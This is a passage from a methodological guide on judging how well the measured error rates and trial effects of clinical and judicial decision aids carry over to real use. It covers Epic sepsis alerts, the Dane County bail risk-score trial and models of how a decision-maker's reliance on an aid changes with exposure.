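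The measured error rate also depends on what is counted, because version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. When the study counted each hospitalisation once, 14.5% of alerts were right, or one in seven, but when it assessed predictions repeatedly through the stay, only 4% were right, or one in 25. The second figure is closer to what doctors would see if the hospital displayed every alert.

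### A moved threshold

Lowering the alert threshold raises the alert rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate together, without changing the distribution of scores. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, Dutta and colleagues found that about 20% of alerts were right. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of cases and 11% of alerts were right. Per 1,000 visits, correct alerts rose from about 18 to 24, while false alarms rose from about 70 to 188. Only about 5% of the added alerts were right, much lower than the overall rate at either threshold.

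Hospitals usually choose their own thresholds. Epic suggested a threshold of 25 as a starting point for evaluating version 2, but expected each health system to set its own after local testing. Two hospitals using the same product can therefore have very different alert rates.

### A different base rate

If only the base rate changes, sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same, but the share of alerts that are correct rises or falls with the base rate. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) combined 45 studies of software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The commercial systems had an average sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Alhasan and colleagues calculated that the share of correct alerts would be as low as 49.6% in emergency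 departments where few scans show a bleed, and as high as 89.1% among high-risk trauma patients. At a base rate of 2%, the commercial systems' average error rates would give a share of 27%.

These calculations assume that sensitivity is the same everywhere. The meta-analysis also found that sensitivity was 7% to 8% lower in routine use than in benchmark tests, although it compared different studies rather than the same system in different settings. A drop of that size would noticeably increase missed bleeds, but at a 2% base rate it would reduce the share of alerts that are correct only from 27% to about 26%.

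### A changed case mix

The odds formula works across sites only if the true cases at the new site resemble those at the old one, and the healthy patients do too. Tuttle and colleagues showed how far this can fail even within one hospital network. They applied a single threshold of 25 to patients of all ages:

| Age | Base rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Correct-alert share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
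| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 8.9% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 32.2% | 14% |

A smaller share of alerts was correct in the oldest group than in the youngest. The base rate was ten times higher in the oldest group, which by itself would have raised that share, but the false-positive rate was 40 times higher. Dutta and colleagues found a related pattern across wards, with an AUC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where many patients without sepsis also have abnormal vital signs or early organ damage.

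When the case mix changes, the overall error rates shift, but the rates within each age group or ward stay about the same. A hospital can then estimate its own overall rates by reweighting the groups to match its patients. If half of its patients were aged 34 to 69 and half were older, the rates in the table would give an overall false-positive rate of about 20%, compared with 12% in the Boston network.

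Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied version 2 in 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For each system, they found the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Base rate among patients analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
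| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Correct-alert share | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Applying the formula to Michigan's error rates and MetroHealth's base rate gives a predicted correct-alert share of 6% at MetroHealth, but the actual share was 20%. Michigan's site is a referral centre with more complex patients, while most sepsis at MetroHealth began in the emergency department, where the model seems to do better. Each of the four health systems had also tuned the model on its own records, so they were not using exactly the same aid.

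A lower false-positive rate can also coincide with a smaller share of correct alerts. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested version 1 in two county emergency departments at the threshold the Michigan researchers had used. It raised alerts in 4.9% of visits and caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply a base rate of 2.5% (the alert rate times the share of correct alerts, divided by sensitivity). The false-positive rate was therefore just under 5%, less than a third of Michigan's, yet a smaller share of alerts was correct. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different stages of care and researchers often define sepsis differently.

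### Drift in the inputs

An aid's inputs can change because different patients arrive or because the hospital records their data differently. Version 2 of the Epic model, for example, is unreliable in the first hour of care if no blood count is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore had to exclude 10–30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. A hospital that began running blood counts faster could change the aid's alerts without changing the software.

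The early COVID-19 pandemic changed inputs and case mix at the same time. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts from version 1 of the sepsis model in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of hospital patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

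Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many low-risk patients, but this alone cannot explain the rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have reached only 14% and the number of alerts would have stayed at 953. The remaining patients must have been sicker, or the model must have scored them differently. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so nobody can tell from their data how many of the extra alerts were false.

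A hospital can see a change in its alert rate or input values the same day, but it has to wait for confirmed diagnoses to measure sensitivity and the false-positive rate. The AUC can miss drift because it depends only on how patients are ranked. If every patient's score rose by five points, the AUC would be unchanged, but more patients would cross the threshold. Dutta and colleagues found no drift over about five months in 2024, but they looked for it with the AUC and another measure that depends only on ranking.

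After rollout, alerts can also affect the records that researchers use to judge them. A common definition counts patients as having sepsis only if staff order cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a false alarm may be counted as a correct alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledged this risk but found that sepsis rates did not change after version 2 was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring.

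### Test sets enriched with positive cases

Developers often add positive cases to a test set because a random sample would contain too few. Suppose they test the aid from the worked example on 500 patients with the condition and 500 without. It produces 400 hits and 25 false alarms, so 94% of its alerts are right. In the clinic with a 2% base rate, only 25% are right. A test set has this problem if its share of positives is far higher than in ordinary practice. Laboratory experiments on reliance often have a high share of positives too. Half of the trials in Dixon and colleagues' experiment contained a failure, so their participants saw far more true alarms than most hospital staff do.

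Sensitivity and the false-positive rate carry over from a test enriched with positive cases only if the developers drew the positive and negative cases at random from the cases the aid will be used on. Moturu, Komolafe and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays*, built a tool that highlights possible tumours in children with a high inherited risk of cancer. Tumours appeared in 4% of the scans and 0.44% of the image slices. The researchers cut the slices into small patches and selected patches so that about 25% contained tumour tissue. They also deliberately included bright areas of healthy tissue that often cause false alarms.

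On these patches, the tool scored 97% on a detection measure that also gave credit for tumour-free patches. On whole scans, it found 27 of 53 tumours in cross-validation and 6 of 7 in a small separate test. It wrongly marked only about 0.5% to 2% of each scan, but tumours took up so little space that falsely marked pixels outnumbered correctly marked ones by at least 50 to 1. This ratio overstates the work of checking them, because a radiologist would see the pixels in groups. Even so, the patch results alone would poorly predict what she would see on whole scans.

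### A replaced or retrained model

A new version of a model can change all its error rates at once. When the four health systems moved to version 2 of the Epic model, they changed only the model behind the alerts, not their procedures. At 60% sensitivity, the share of alerts that were correct was 7% to 14% for version 1 and 13% to 26% for version 2. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using version 2 and more than 100 were still using version 1, so a report on "the Epic sepsis model" is incomplete unless it gives the version.

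A more accurate version of a decision aid can still make the person and the aid perform worse together if its errors are unfamiliar. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, asked online workers to judge whether 150 objects were defective, with help from a simulated assistant that was right 80% of the time. Workers who accepted its answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead get a guaranteed correct answer and earn nothing for that object. Accepting every answer from the assistant would earn nothing on average, so workers made money only by learning where it went wrong, for example on blue squares.

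After 75 objects, the researchers replaced the assistant with one that was right 85% of the time. Workers who got the new assistant did better than those who kept the old one if it made no new errors, but worse if some of its errors were new, because they had to learn again when to trust it.

For example, a worker who had learned all the old assistant's errors would accept the 80% of answers that were right and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. If the new assistant is wrong on 15% of objects, all of them ones where she has learned to trust it, she earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object until she notices. Once she has learned the new errors, she can earn 3.4 cents, slightly more than before the update.

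Bansal and colleagues measured this risk with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example, the score is 65/80, or 81%. They trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, using 200 examples for the old version and 5,000 for the new one. The new version had a higher AUC in every pair, but the compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. Penalising new errors during training raised the scores, at first with little loss of performance.

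The workers had immediate feedback, and the assistant's errors followed simple, visible rules. A doctor may have neither advantage, so she may take much longer to notice that the errors have changed. But she may also never have learned the old pattern well enough to lose much when it changes.

Aids built on language models face this problem more often, because developers replace the underlying models quickly. *MUSCLE* (2024) examined updates to several families of language models and found that in some cases more than 60% of results got worse, especially when the new model was only slightly better overall. Some of the highest figures came from summarising text, where the measure counted even small declines in quality.

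Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared six pairs of small, openly available models released between 2023 and 2025, some only two or three months apart. Average accuracy rose in every pair, but each new model got some questions wrong that its predecessor had answered correctly. They found no warning sign that predicted these errors for every task and update. On a multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence predicted them fairly well among questions the old model had answered correctly (AUC 0.82 to 0.85), but only weakly across all questions (0.59 to 0.63). A hospital would usually have to rely on the weaker prediction, because it would not know which of the old model's answers were right.

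Neither study of language models included human users, so they show that new errors are common but not how much those errors harm joint decisions. They do suggest that before an update, a hospital can run both versions on the same stored cases with known outcomes and count the new false alarms and new misses separately, because two versions with identical error rates can still fail on different patients. If a year-long trial uses a model that its supplier replaces every three months, the trial's average result may combine the results of four models, none of which will still be in use at rollout.

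### What to request from a trial report

Someone judging whether a trial's error rates will hold elsewhere should ask for:

- the threshold, who chose it and whether it changed during the trial
- the alert rate, with a note on whether it counts patients, visits or individual alerts, and whether the software muted repeats
- the base rate among the cases in the trial, with the exact definition of a true case and any exclusions
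- both error rates, meaning the share of true cases missed and the false-positive rate, broken down by site and by major patient group
- the model version, including any local tuning and every update during the trial
- the dates on which the trial started and ended, and the dates of the data used to train and test the model

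## Choosing whether to randomise cases or decision-makers

A trial report can be misleading even if it gives the correct threshold, base rate and error rates, because how researchers assign cases also determines how often each decision-maker sees the aid. Most of the debate about this concerns one field trial, which tested a risk score for people awaiting trial in Dane County, Wisconsin.

### The Dane County trial

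After an arrest in Dane County, a judge holds a short hearing to decide the terms of the person's release until trial. The judge can accept a signed promise to return to court, called a signature bond, or require a cash deposit. The decision aid is the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history but not race or gender. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime on six-level scales, and it flags a raised risk of violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with some other information to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

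*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of the aid with one judge. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the number was even. Prosecutors could not see the numbers in advance, so they could not steer a case into either group. The analysis covers 1,891 first cases from the first year of the 30-month trial, with a year of follow-up.

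| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail of $1,000 or less | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Cash bail above $1,000 | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. There were hints that it made the judge more lenient towards women and harsher towards higher-risk men, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. But only 400 of the 1,891 defendants were women, and Imai and colleagues describe the data as preliminary.

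The averages hide some response to the aid. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reanalysed the trial and compared the judge's decision with the recommendation in every case, including those where the judge never saw it:

| Recommendation and decision | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Recommendation cash bail, decision signature bond | 195 | 162 |
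| Recommendation signature bond, decision cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |

The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the score was hidden and 24.5% when it was visible. If the two groups of cases were otherwise alike, seeing the score led the judge to follow the recommendation in about 19% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed (5.6 out of 30.1). This estimate of responsiveness is rough, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The use of cash bail barely changed because some decisions became harsher and others more lenient.

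### Whether the judge decided better

Researchers cannot directly count a judge's mistakes, because if the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that researchers can still use a randomised trial to find out whether the number of mistakes changed.

When the outcome is new crime, people who received a signature bond and committed no new crime made up 52.4% of cases with the score hidden and 53.1% with it shown. Because of the randomisation, both groups should contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond, so needless cash bail must have fallen by the same 0.7 percentage points. The opposite mistake, a signature bond followed by a new crime, can be observed directly, and it fell from 22.4% to 21.3% of cases. Together, the two kinds of mistake fell by 1.8 percentage points,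 a difference that chance could easily produce. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more elaborate estimator and found no significant improvement for any of the three outcomes.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the recommendations would have performed without a judge. No case in the trial was decided that way, so they could calculate only a range. Even so, the recommendations would clearly have led to more needless cash bail. They were for cash bail in 36% of cases, whereas the judge set it in about 25%. Which system is better depends on how bad each mistake is. For missed court dates, the evidence favoured the judge if needless cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, it favoured the judge even if needless cash bail was only 0.35 times as bad as the crime. It did not favour the recommendations alone at any weighting from 0.01 to 100. Because the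 data were interim, Ben-Michael and colleagues present these results as an illustration of their method.

A judge who often overrides such an aid may be right to do so. If wider use led the judge to follow the aid more often, the aid would change more decisions without necessarily improving them. The trial could not show whether wider use would have this effect on the judge, because its one judge saw the score in about half of all cases throughout.

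### A model in which responsiveness changes

Raji and Liu model how a judge who sees the aid in every case might behave differently. Each case has a recommended decision and a default decision, λ, which the judge would make without the aid. The judge follows the default if the aid is hidden or if the two decisions agree. If the aid is visible and the decisions differ, the judge adopts the recommendation with probability *J*, the judge's responsiveness, and otherwise keeps the default.

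In many earlier studies, responsiveness is a fixed trait of the person. In the simplest form of this model, it changes in one of three ways:

- **Exposure:** *J* = *b* + *a* × (cases with the aid shown / all cases so far)
- **Capacity constraint:** *J* = *b* − *a* × ("high risk" predictions shown / all cases so far)
- **Low trust:** *J* = *b* − *a* × (wrong predictions shown / all cases so far)

The judge starts with baseline responsiveness *b*, and *a* measures how strongly the judge's experience changes it. Both are positive, and *a* must be small enough to keep *J* between 0 and 1. (In the earlier formula for the correct-alert share, *b* stood for the base rate.)

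The exposure version assumes that people like to treat all their cases the same way. A judge who seldom sees the score may ignore it to stay consistent, but one who always sees it may use it routinely. Under the capacity constraint, the judge can act on only a limited number of "high risk" predictions. Laboratory experiments on false alarms broadly support the direction of the low-trust version. The evidence on capacity is mixed, and Raji and Liu acknowledge that overloaded people sometimes rely on an aid more.

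They also describe an all-or-nothing form. In its exposure version, the judge always follows the recommendation when exposure is above a cut-off, τ, and never follows it when exposure is below τ. If τ is 60%, a trial that shows the aid on half of cases will find no effect, and a full rollout will produce the largest effect possible.

### Why each version breaks the no-interference assumption

Suppose the aid is visible in a judge's eleventh case and its recommendation differs from the judge's default. Let *b* be 0.5 and *a* be 0.4, and compare a history in which the judge saw the aid in none of the first ten cases with one in which the judge saw it in all ten.

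In the exposure version, responsiveness is 0.5 after the first history and 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.9 after the second. In the capacity version, if four of the ten predictions were "high risk", responsiveness is 0.5 if the judge saw none of the predictions and 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.34 if the judge saw them all. In the low-trust version, if three of the ten predictions were wrong, responsiveness is 0.5 if the judge saw none of the predictions and 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.38 if the judge saw them all and found out about the errors.

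The eleventh case and its treatment are the same in both histories, but the chance that the judge adopts the recommendation depends on what the researchers assigned to other people's cases, which is interference. Raji and Liu prove more generally that interference occurs whenever responsiveness only rises, or only falls, as the judge sees the aid in more of the earlier cases, at least one earlier assignment affects responsiveness, and the recommendation sometimes differs from the default.

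In the model, the problem arises only in cases where the judge sees the aid. When the aid is hidden, the judge always returns to the default, so the comparison group still shows how judges decide without the aid. Real judges may also apply what they have learned from the scores to cases where they see no score, as the doctors in the kidney-alert trial might have done. Raji and Liu mention this possibility but mostly leave it out of their calculations.

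### The gap between the two designs

Raji and Liu compare two ways to run a trial with two identical judges, each of whom hears half of the cases. In a case-level design, each judge sees the aid in a random half of their cases. In a decision-maker-level design, one judge always sees it and the other never does. Both designs show the aid in half of all cases, but they differ in how often each judge sees it.

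Four more symbols are needed:

- *e* is exposure, the share of a judge's past cases in which the aid was visible.
- ρ is the recommended rate of detention minus the default rate. It is the change in the detention rate that would follow if the judge adopted every recommendation.
- γ is the alert rate, the share of all cases with a "high risk" prediction.
- θ is the error rate, the share of all predictions that are wrong.

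When a judge sees the aid, detention changes on average by *J* × ρ. After many cases, the judge's running averages settle, so *J* can be written in terms of *e*. In the exposure version, *J* = *b* + *ae*. A trial that randomises cases has *e* = ½ and measures an effect of (*b* + *a*/2)ρ. A trial that randomises judges measures (*b* + *a*)ρ, because a judge who always sees the aid has *e* = 1. The second effect minus the first is *a*ρ/2.

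| Version | Responsiveness | Case-level trial | Decision-maker-level trial | Second minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | *b* + *ae* | (*b* + *a*/2)ρ | (*b* + *a*)ρ | *a*ρ/2 |
| Capacity constraint | *b* − *ae*γ | (*b* − *a*γ/2)ρ | (*b* − *a*γ)ρ | −*a*ργ/2 |
| Low trust | *b* − *ae*θ | (*b* − *a*θ/2)ρ | (*b* − *a*θ)ρ | −*a*ρθ/2 |

Randomising decision-makers captures the effect of full deployment, because it compares a judge who always has the aid with one who never does. Randomising cases therefore underestimates this effect in the exposure version and overestimates it in the other two.

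All three influences could operate at once, which makes the direction of the error hard to predict. If *a* were the same for each and their effects added up, the gap would be *a*ρ(1 − γ − θ)/2. Exposure would then outweigh the other two unless the alert rate and the error rate summed to more than 100%. But there is no reason to expect the three to be equally strong.

In the Dane County cases with the score hidden, the recommendation was harsher than the judge 195 times and more lenient 89 times, so ρ is 106 out of 943, or about 11 percentage points. With *a* at 0.4, the gap would be about 2.2 points in the exposure version. With an alert rate of 36%, it would be about 0.8 points in the other direction under the capacity constraint. Chance alone could shift the trial's estimate for cash bail by about four points either way. A bias from the design would therefore be hard to detect in a trial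 of this size, though it could easily exceed the measured effect of 0.4 points.

ρ can also be a poor guide to how much an aid matters. If an aid recommended detention exactly as often as the judge but for different people, ρ would be zero. Every gap in the table would be zero too, even if the aid changed a third of all decisions. Researchers who expect changes in both directions should apply the same reasoning separately to cases where the aid is harsher than the judge and cases where it is more lenient.

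### How a higher false-positive rate enters

The false-positive rate does not appear in the table, but it is part of both γ and θ. With *h* for sensitivity, *f* for the false-positive rate and π for the base rate,

γ = *h*π + *f*(1 − π)

θ = (1 − *h*)π + *f*(1 − π).

False alarms count towards both the alert rate, which also includes hits, and the error rate, which also includes misses. At a base rate of 10%, each extra percentage point on the false-positive rate adds 0.9 points to both. In the clinic that lowered its threshold for kidney alerts, the alert rate rose from 11.5% to 27% and the error rate from 7.5% to 19%. The lower threshold also caught more injuries, which raised the alert rate further but slightly offset the rise in the error rate.

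Suppose that the low-trust version is true, with *b* = 0.5, *a* = 0.4 and ρ = 0.2. In a trial, decision-makers see the aid on half of cases, and 10% of its predictions are wrong. After rollout, they see it on every case, and 30% of its predictions are wrong.

| Error rate | Aid shown on half of cases | Aid shown on every case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | *J* = 0.48, effect 9.6 points | *J* = 0.46, effect 9.2 points |
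| 30% | *J* = 0.44, effect 8.8 points | *J* = 0.38, effect 7.6 points |

The trial finds an effect of 9.6 percentage points, but the rollout produces 7.6. A trial that randomised decision-makers at the original error rate would have found 9.2 points. That would have corrected only 0.4 points of the 2-point gap, because randomising decision-makers corrects for exposure but not for changes in the aid. The other 1.6 points come from the aid's extra errors in the rollout.

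The calculation holds ρ fixed at 0.2, which is often unrealistic. If the error rate rises because managers have lowered the threshold, the aid will recommend action in more cases, and ρ will rise too. If ρ exceeded about 0.25, the aid would change the overall rate of action by more than it did in the trial, despite the lower responsiveness. Many of the additional actions would be mistakes, so the aid's effect on decisions can grow while its effect on their quality falls.

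The result also depends on which cases the decision-maker counts when judging how often the aid is wrong. The low-trust formula divides wrong predictions by all cases so far, including those in which the aid was hidden, so a judge who sees the aid half as often feels half as much distrust. Dividing by only the predictions the judge saw seems at least as natural. Responsiveness would then be *b* − *a*θ at any exposure above zero, and both designs would measure an effect of 9.2 points at the original error rate. The effect after rollout would still be 7.6 points.

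The human-factors benchmark for compliance is the share of alerts that are correct, which stays the same when a trial hides a random half of the alerts. Annoyance and workload probably depend more on the number of false alarms per day, which hiding alerts reduces. The results of a trial that randomises cases are therefore more likely to carry over to deployment if people judge the aid by its accuracy than if they tire of its alerts.

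### The dispute over the spillover test

Imai and colleagues assumed that cases did not interfere with one another. To support this assumption, they ran a statistical test for spillover and analysed only each person's first case. Using only first cases prevents a person's earlier hearing from affecting a later one, but the judge can still remember other people's cases.

The researchers knew the date of each hearing but not the order of cases within a day, so they tested whether decisions on one hearing date depended on how many of the previous date's cases had come with a score. To see what chance would produce, they kept the assignments on every second date and repeatedly redrew those on the dates in between by simulated coin toss. The association was at least as strong as the real one in 71% of the simulations (p = 0.71), so they found no sign of spillover.

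Raji and Liu reply that such a test cannot detect the interference in their model, because responsiveness in that model depends on average exposure over all earlier cases. With a coin toss for every case, that average will usually be within 10 percentage points of 50% after 100 cases, and within about 3 after 1,000. With *a* at 0.4, responsiveness would then vary by only about 0.01 either way. The judge may be far less responsive than at full exposure, but the data contain almost no variation that could show it. Raji and Liu describe such tests as reordering the cases, whereas Imai and colleagues redrew the assignments. The objection still applies, because redrawing with a fair coin also leaves the long-run average near 50%.

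The test is better suited to detecting spillover when a judge reacts mainly to the previous hearing date. Each date had about seven cases, so the share with a score varied a good deal from one date to the next, and the test could in principle have picked up such a reaction. But it had little power even for this. Imai and colleagues calculated that it would have an 80% chance of detecting spillover only if a change from no scores to all scores on the previous date multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. They therefore advised caution.

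The effects in the model are much smaller. Suppose responsiveness depended only on the previous date's exposure, with *a* at 0.4 and the ρ of about 11 points found in Dane County. Going from no scores to all scores would then raise the use of cash bail by about 4.5 points among cases with a score and not at all among the others. Overall use would rise from about 25% to 27%, multiplying the odds by only 1.1. The test would almost certainly miss an effect this small, so its result is compatible with both sides of the dispute.

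Raji and Liu looked at daily patterns in the same data. On days when the judge saw more scores, the judge agreed with the recommendation more often in cases with a score (a correlation of 0.26) and less often in cases without one (−0.18). They call this far from conclusive. Their figures may also be flawed. Their average daily agreement rates are 70.1% with a score and 65.9% without, but the case counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues give 75.5% and 69.9%. Possibly, days without any cases of one kind were entered as 0% agreement for that kind, which would lower both averages and push the two correlations in the directions reported. This would not obviously explain a similar correlation of 0.24 that Raji and Liu found with the next day's agreement.

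A convincing test would need large, lasting differences in how often the aid is shown, either between decision-makers or over time. The Dane County trial had one judge and a constant 50% chance of showing the score, so no reanalysis can show how that judge would have behaved if shown the score in every case.

### What the simulations add

Raji and Liu also ran simulations on the Dane County records. They divided the one judge's cases among two or three imaginary judges who behaved as the model describes, recalculated the aid's effect on decisions, and reported how far each result differed from the original estimate. They did not change which cases had a score or what people did after release.

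The first simulation varied exposure by dividing the cases with scores differently among imaginary judges. With two judges, either each took half of these cases or one took them all. With three, the split was either a third each or 60%, 30% and 10%. The measured effect was largest when one judge took every case with a score, as the exposure formula predicts. The choice of design changed the estimate by a factor of up to ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. However, the data include only 154 non-white women, and a ratio can be large because the smaller estimate is close to zero.

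Raji and Liu chose the values of *a* and *b* instead of estimating them, and they also lacked true default decisions. When the judge saw a score, nobody knows what the decision would have been without it, so Raji and Liu used the judge's actual decision as the default. But the score may already have influenced that decision, so the simulated judge can respond to it a second time. If the judge gave way in roughly a fifth of disagreements, as the case counts suggest, a noticeable share of these "defaults" differ from what the judge would have decided without the score. Raji and Liu acknowledge this and say that the simulations are meant to illustrate the model, not to support statistical conclusions.

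The low-trust version also fits bail poorly. It requires prompt feedback on every prediction, and it requires that the judge's decision not affect the outcome, but detaining someone clearly does affect it. Raji and Liu suggest that medical diagnosis fits better, since a patient either has the disease or does not, whatever the doctor does.

In the second simulation, which changed the score at which the aid recommends detention, a lower threshold led to a smaller measured effect according to the main text but a larger one according to the appendix. Either result is possible under the model. A lower threshold raises the alert rate, which reduces responsiveness under the capacity constraint, but it can also raise ρ because the aid recommends detention more often. In the all-or-nothing form of the model, responsiveness can drop to zero, which eliminates the effect. In the gradual form, the rise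 in ρ can outweigh the loss of responsiveness. The two descriptions might therefore refer to different forms of the model, and both results need checking against the published plots and code before anyone quotes them.

Raji and Liu report that a "boost" of 0.1 in the third simulation raised the share of correct recommendations from about 54% to about 67%. The appendix describes the boost as correcting 10% of the wrong recommendations, but since 46% were wrong, that would raise the share to only about 59%. Even if the boost corrected wrong recommendations equal to 10% of all cases, the share would reach only 64%. The number of simulation runs also differs, with 1,000 in the main text and 100 in much of the appendix. The algebra behind the gap between the two designs does not depend on the simulations, so these discrepancies do not affect it.

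### Weighing bias against precision

Decision-maker-level trials may measure the effect that managers want to know, but they need many decision-makers because judges differ in how harsh they are. If one judge always saw the aid and another never did, nobody could separate the effect of the aid from the difference between the judges. Raji and Liu avoid this problem by assuming that judges are identical. It hardly arises in a case-level trial, which compares each judge's cases with the aid to the same judge's cases without it.

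Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of cases per decision-maker and *r* is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between decision-makers. Suppose that 20 judges hear 100 cases each and that *r* is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so 2,000 cases carry about as much information as 336 independent ones. If judges detain about a quarter of defendants, the typical error from chance (the standard error) is about 1.9 percentage points for a case-level trial and 4.7 points for a decision-maker-level one.

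The choice depends on whether that loss outweighs the bias of a case-level trial. In the exposure version, with *a* = 0.4 and ρ = 0.2, a case-level trial underestimates the full-deployment effect by 4 points. Its typical total error, found by adding the squares of the bias and the chance error and taking the square root, is about 4.4 points, slightly less than the 4.7 points of the unbiased decision-maker-level trial. If 100 judges heard 20 cases each, the decision-maker-level trial would have a typical error of 2.7 points and would be the better choice. In the low-trust version with a 10% error rate, the bias is 0.4 points, and the case-level trial is the better choice in both situations.

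A hospital with a dozen doctors has good reason to randomise patients, provided it does not treat the result as an estimate of the effect of full deployment. A court system or hospital chain with hundreds of decision-makers has enough to randomise them instead, but it should also consider whether they talk to each other or share cases. For example, a doctor without alerts who takes over a colleague's patient may inherit decisions that the alerts prompted.

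A larger organisation can combine the two designs. Economists have long used two-level trials when they suspect interference, randomly assigning different treatment rates to different groups. Researchers could assign a third of decision-makers to see the aid on every case, a third on a random half of cases, and a third never. Comparing cases with and without the aid in the middle group gives the ordinary case-level estimate. Comparing the first group with the last gives the full-deployment effect, and the difference between the two estimates shows how much exposure matters. If the middle group decides cases without the aid differently from the group that never sees it, the middle group is applying what it learned from the aid to those cases, which the model by Raji and Liu leaves out.

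Comparisons between the three groups still depend on the number of decision-makers, so a trial with few of them may not distinguish a serious exposure effect from none. Staggering the start and end of assistance can help, because researchers can then also compare people with themselves at different times.

Exposure is only part of the problem if the aid itself will change. Raji and Liu call for trials that compare several thresholds and prediction systems, as well as several levels of exposure. In the low-trust example, four-fifths of the fall from 9.6 to 7.6 points came from the higher error rate at full exposure. If managers expect to lower the threshold after the trial, they would learn more by assigning some decision-makers to the lower threshold from the start than by changing how often people see the original aid.

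## Measuring reliance during the trial

Researchers can learn from a trial that an aid changed outcomes without learning how decision-makers used it. To predict what decision-makers will do when the aid's errors change, researchers also need to measure reliance. Agreement, or how often decisions match the aid's recommendations, is not enough to measure reliance because people also agree with an aid when they would have made the same decision without it.

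### Why agreement misleads

Suppose two hospitals test the same software, which recommends for or against treating each patient. Each hospital shows doctors the recommendation for a random 1,000 patients. For another 1,000, the software stores the recommendation but doctors do not see it.

| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match a visible recommendation | 850 | 850 |
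| Decisions that match a hidden recommendation | 830 | 650 |
| Extra matches when doctors see it | 20 | 200 |
| Disagreements when the recommendation is hidden | 170 | 350 |
| Share of those disagreements that the aid removes | 12% | 57% |

Doctors at both hospitals agree with the aid in 85% of cases, but at Hospital A they would have made the same decision without it in nearly all of those cases. If the aid got worse, its errors would be much more likely to change decisions at Hospital B than at Hospital A.

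An aid can also be useful without raising agreement, so a trial that measures only agreement can miss its benefit. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial covering 4,681 households reported to a US child-protection agency. Teams of social workers decided which reports to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 for a child's risk of entering foster care, and they did so in at least 73% of decisions. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although teams investigated no more families overall and no more of the high-scoring children. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score led teams to focus on information it did not include, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances.

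Asking people how much they trust an aid can help explain their behaviour, but it cannot replace a record of what they do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Some people may say they trust an aid because it usually agrees with them, and others may distrust an aid but have to use it.

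### Asking for a first judgement

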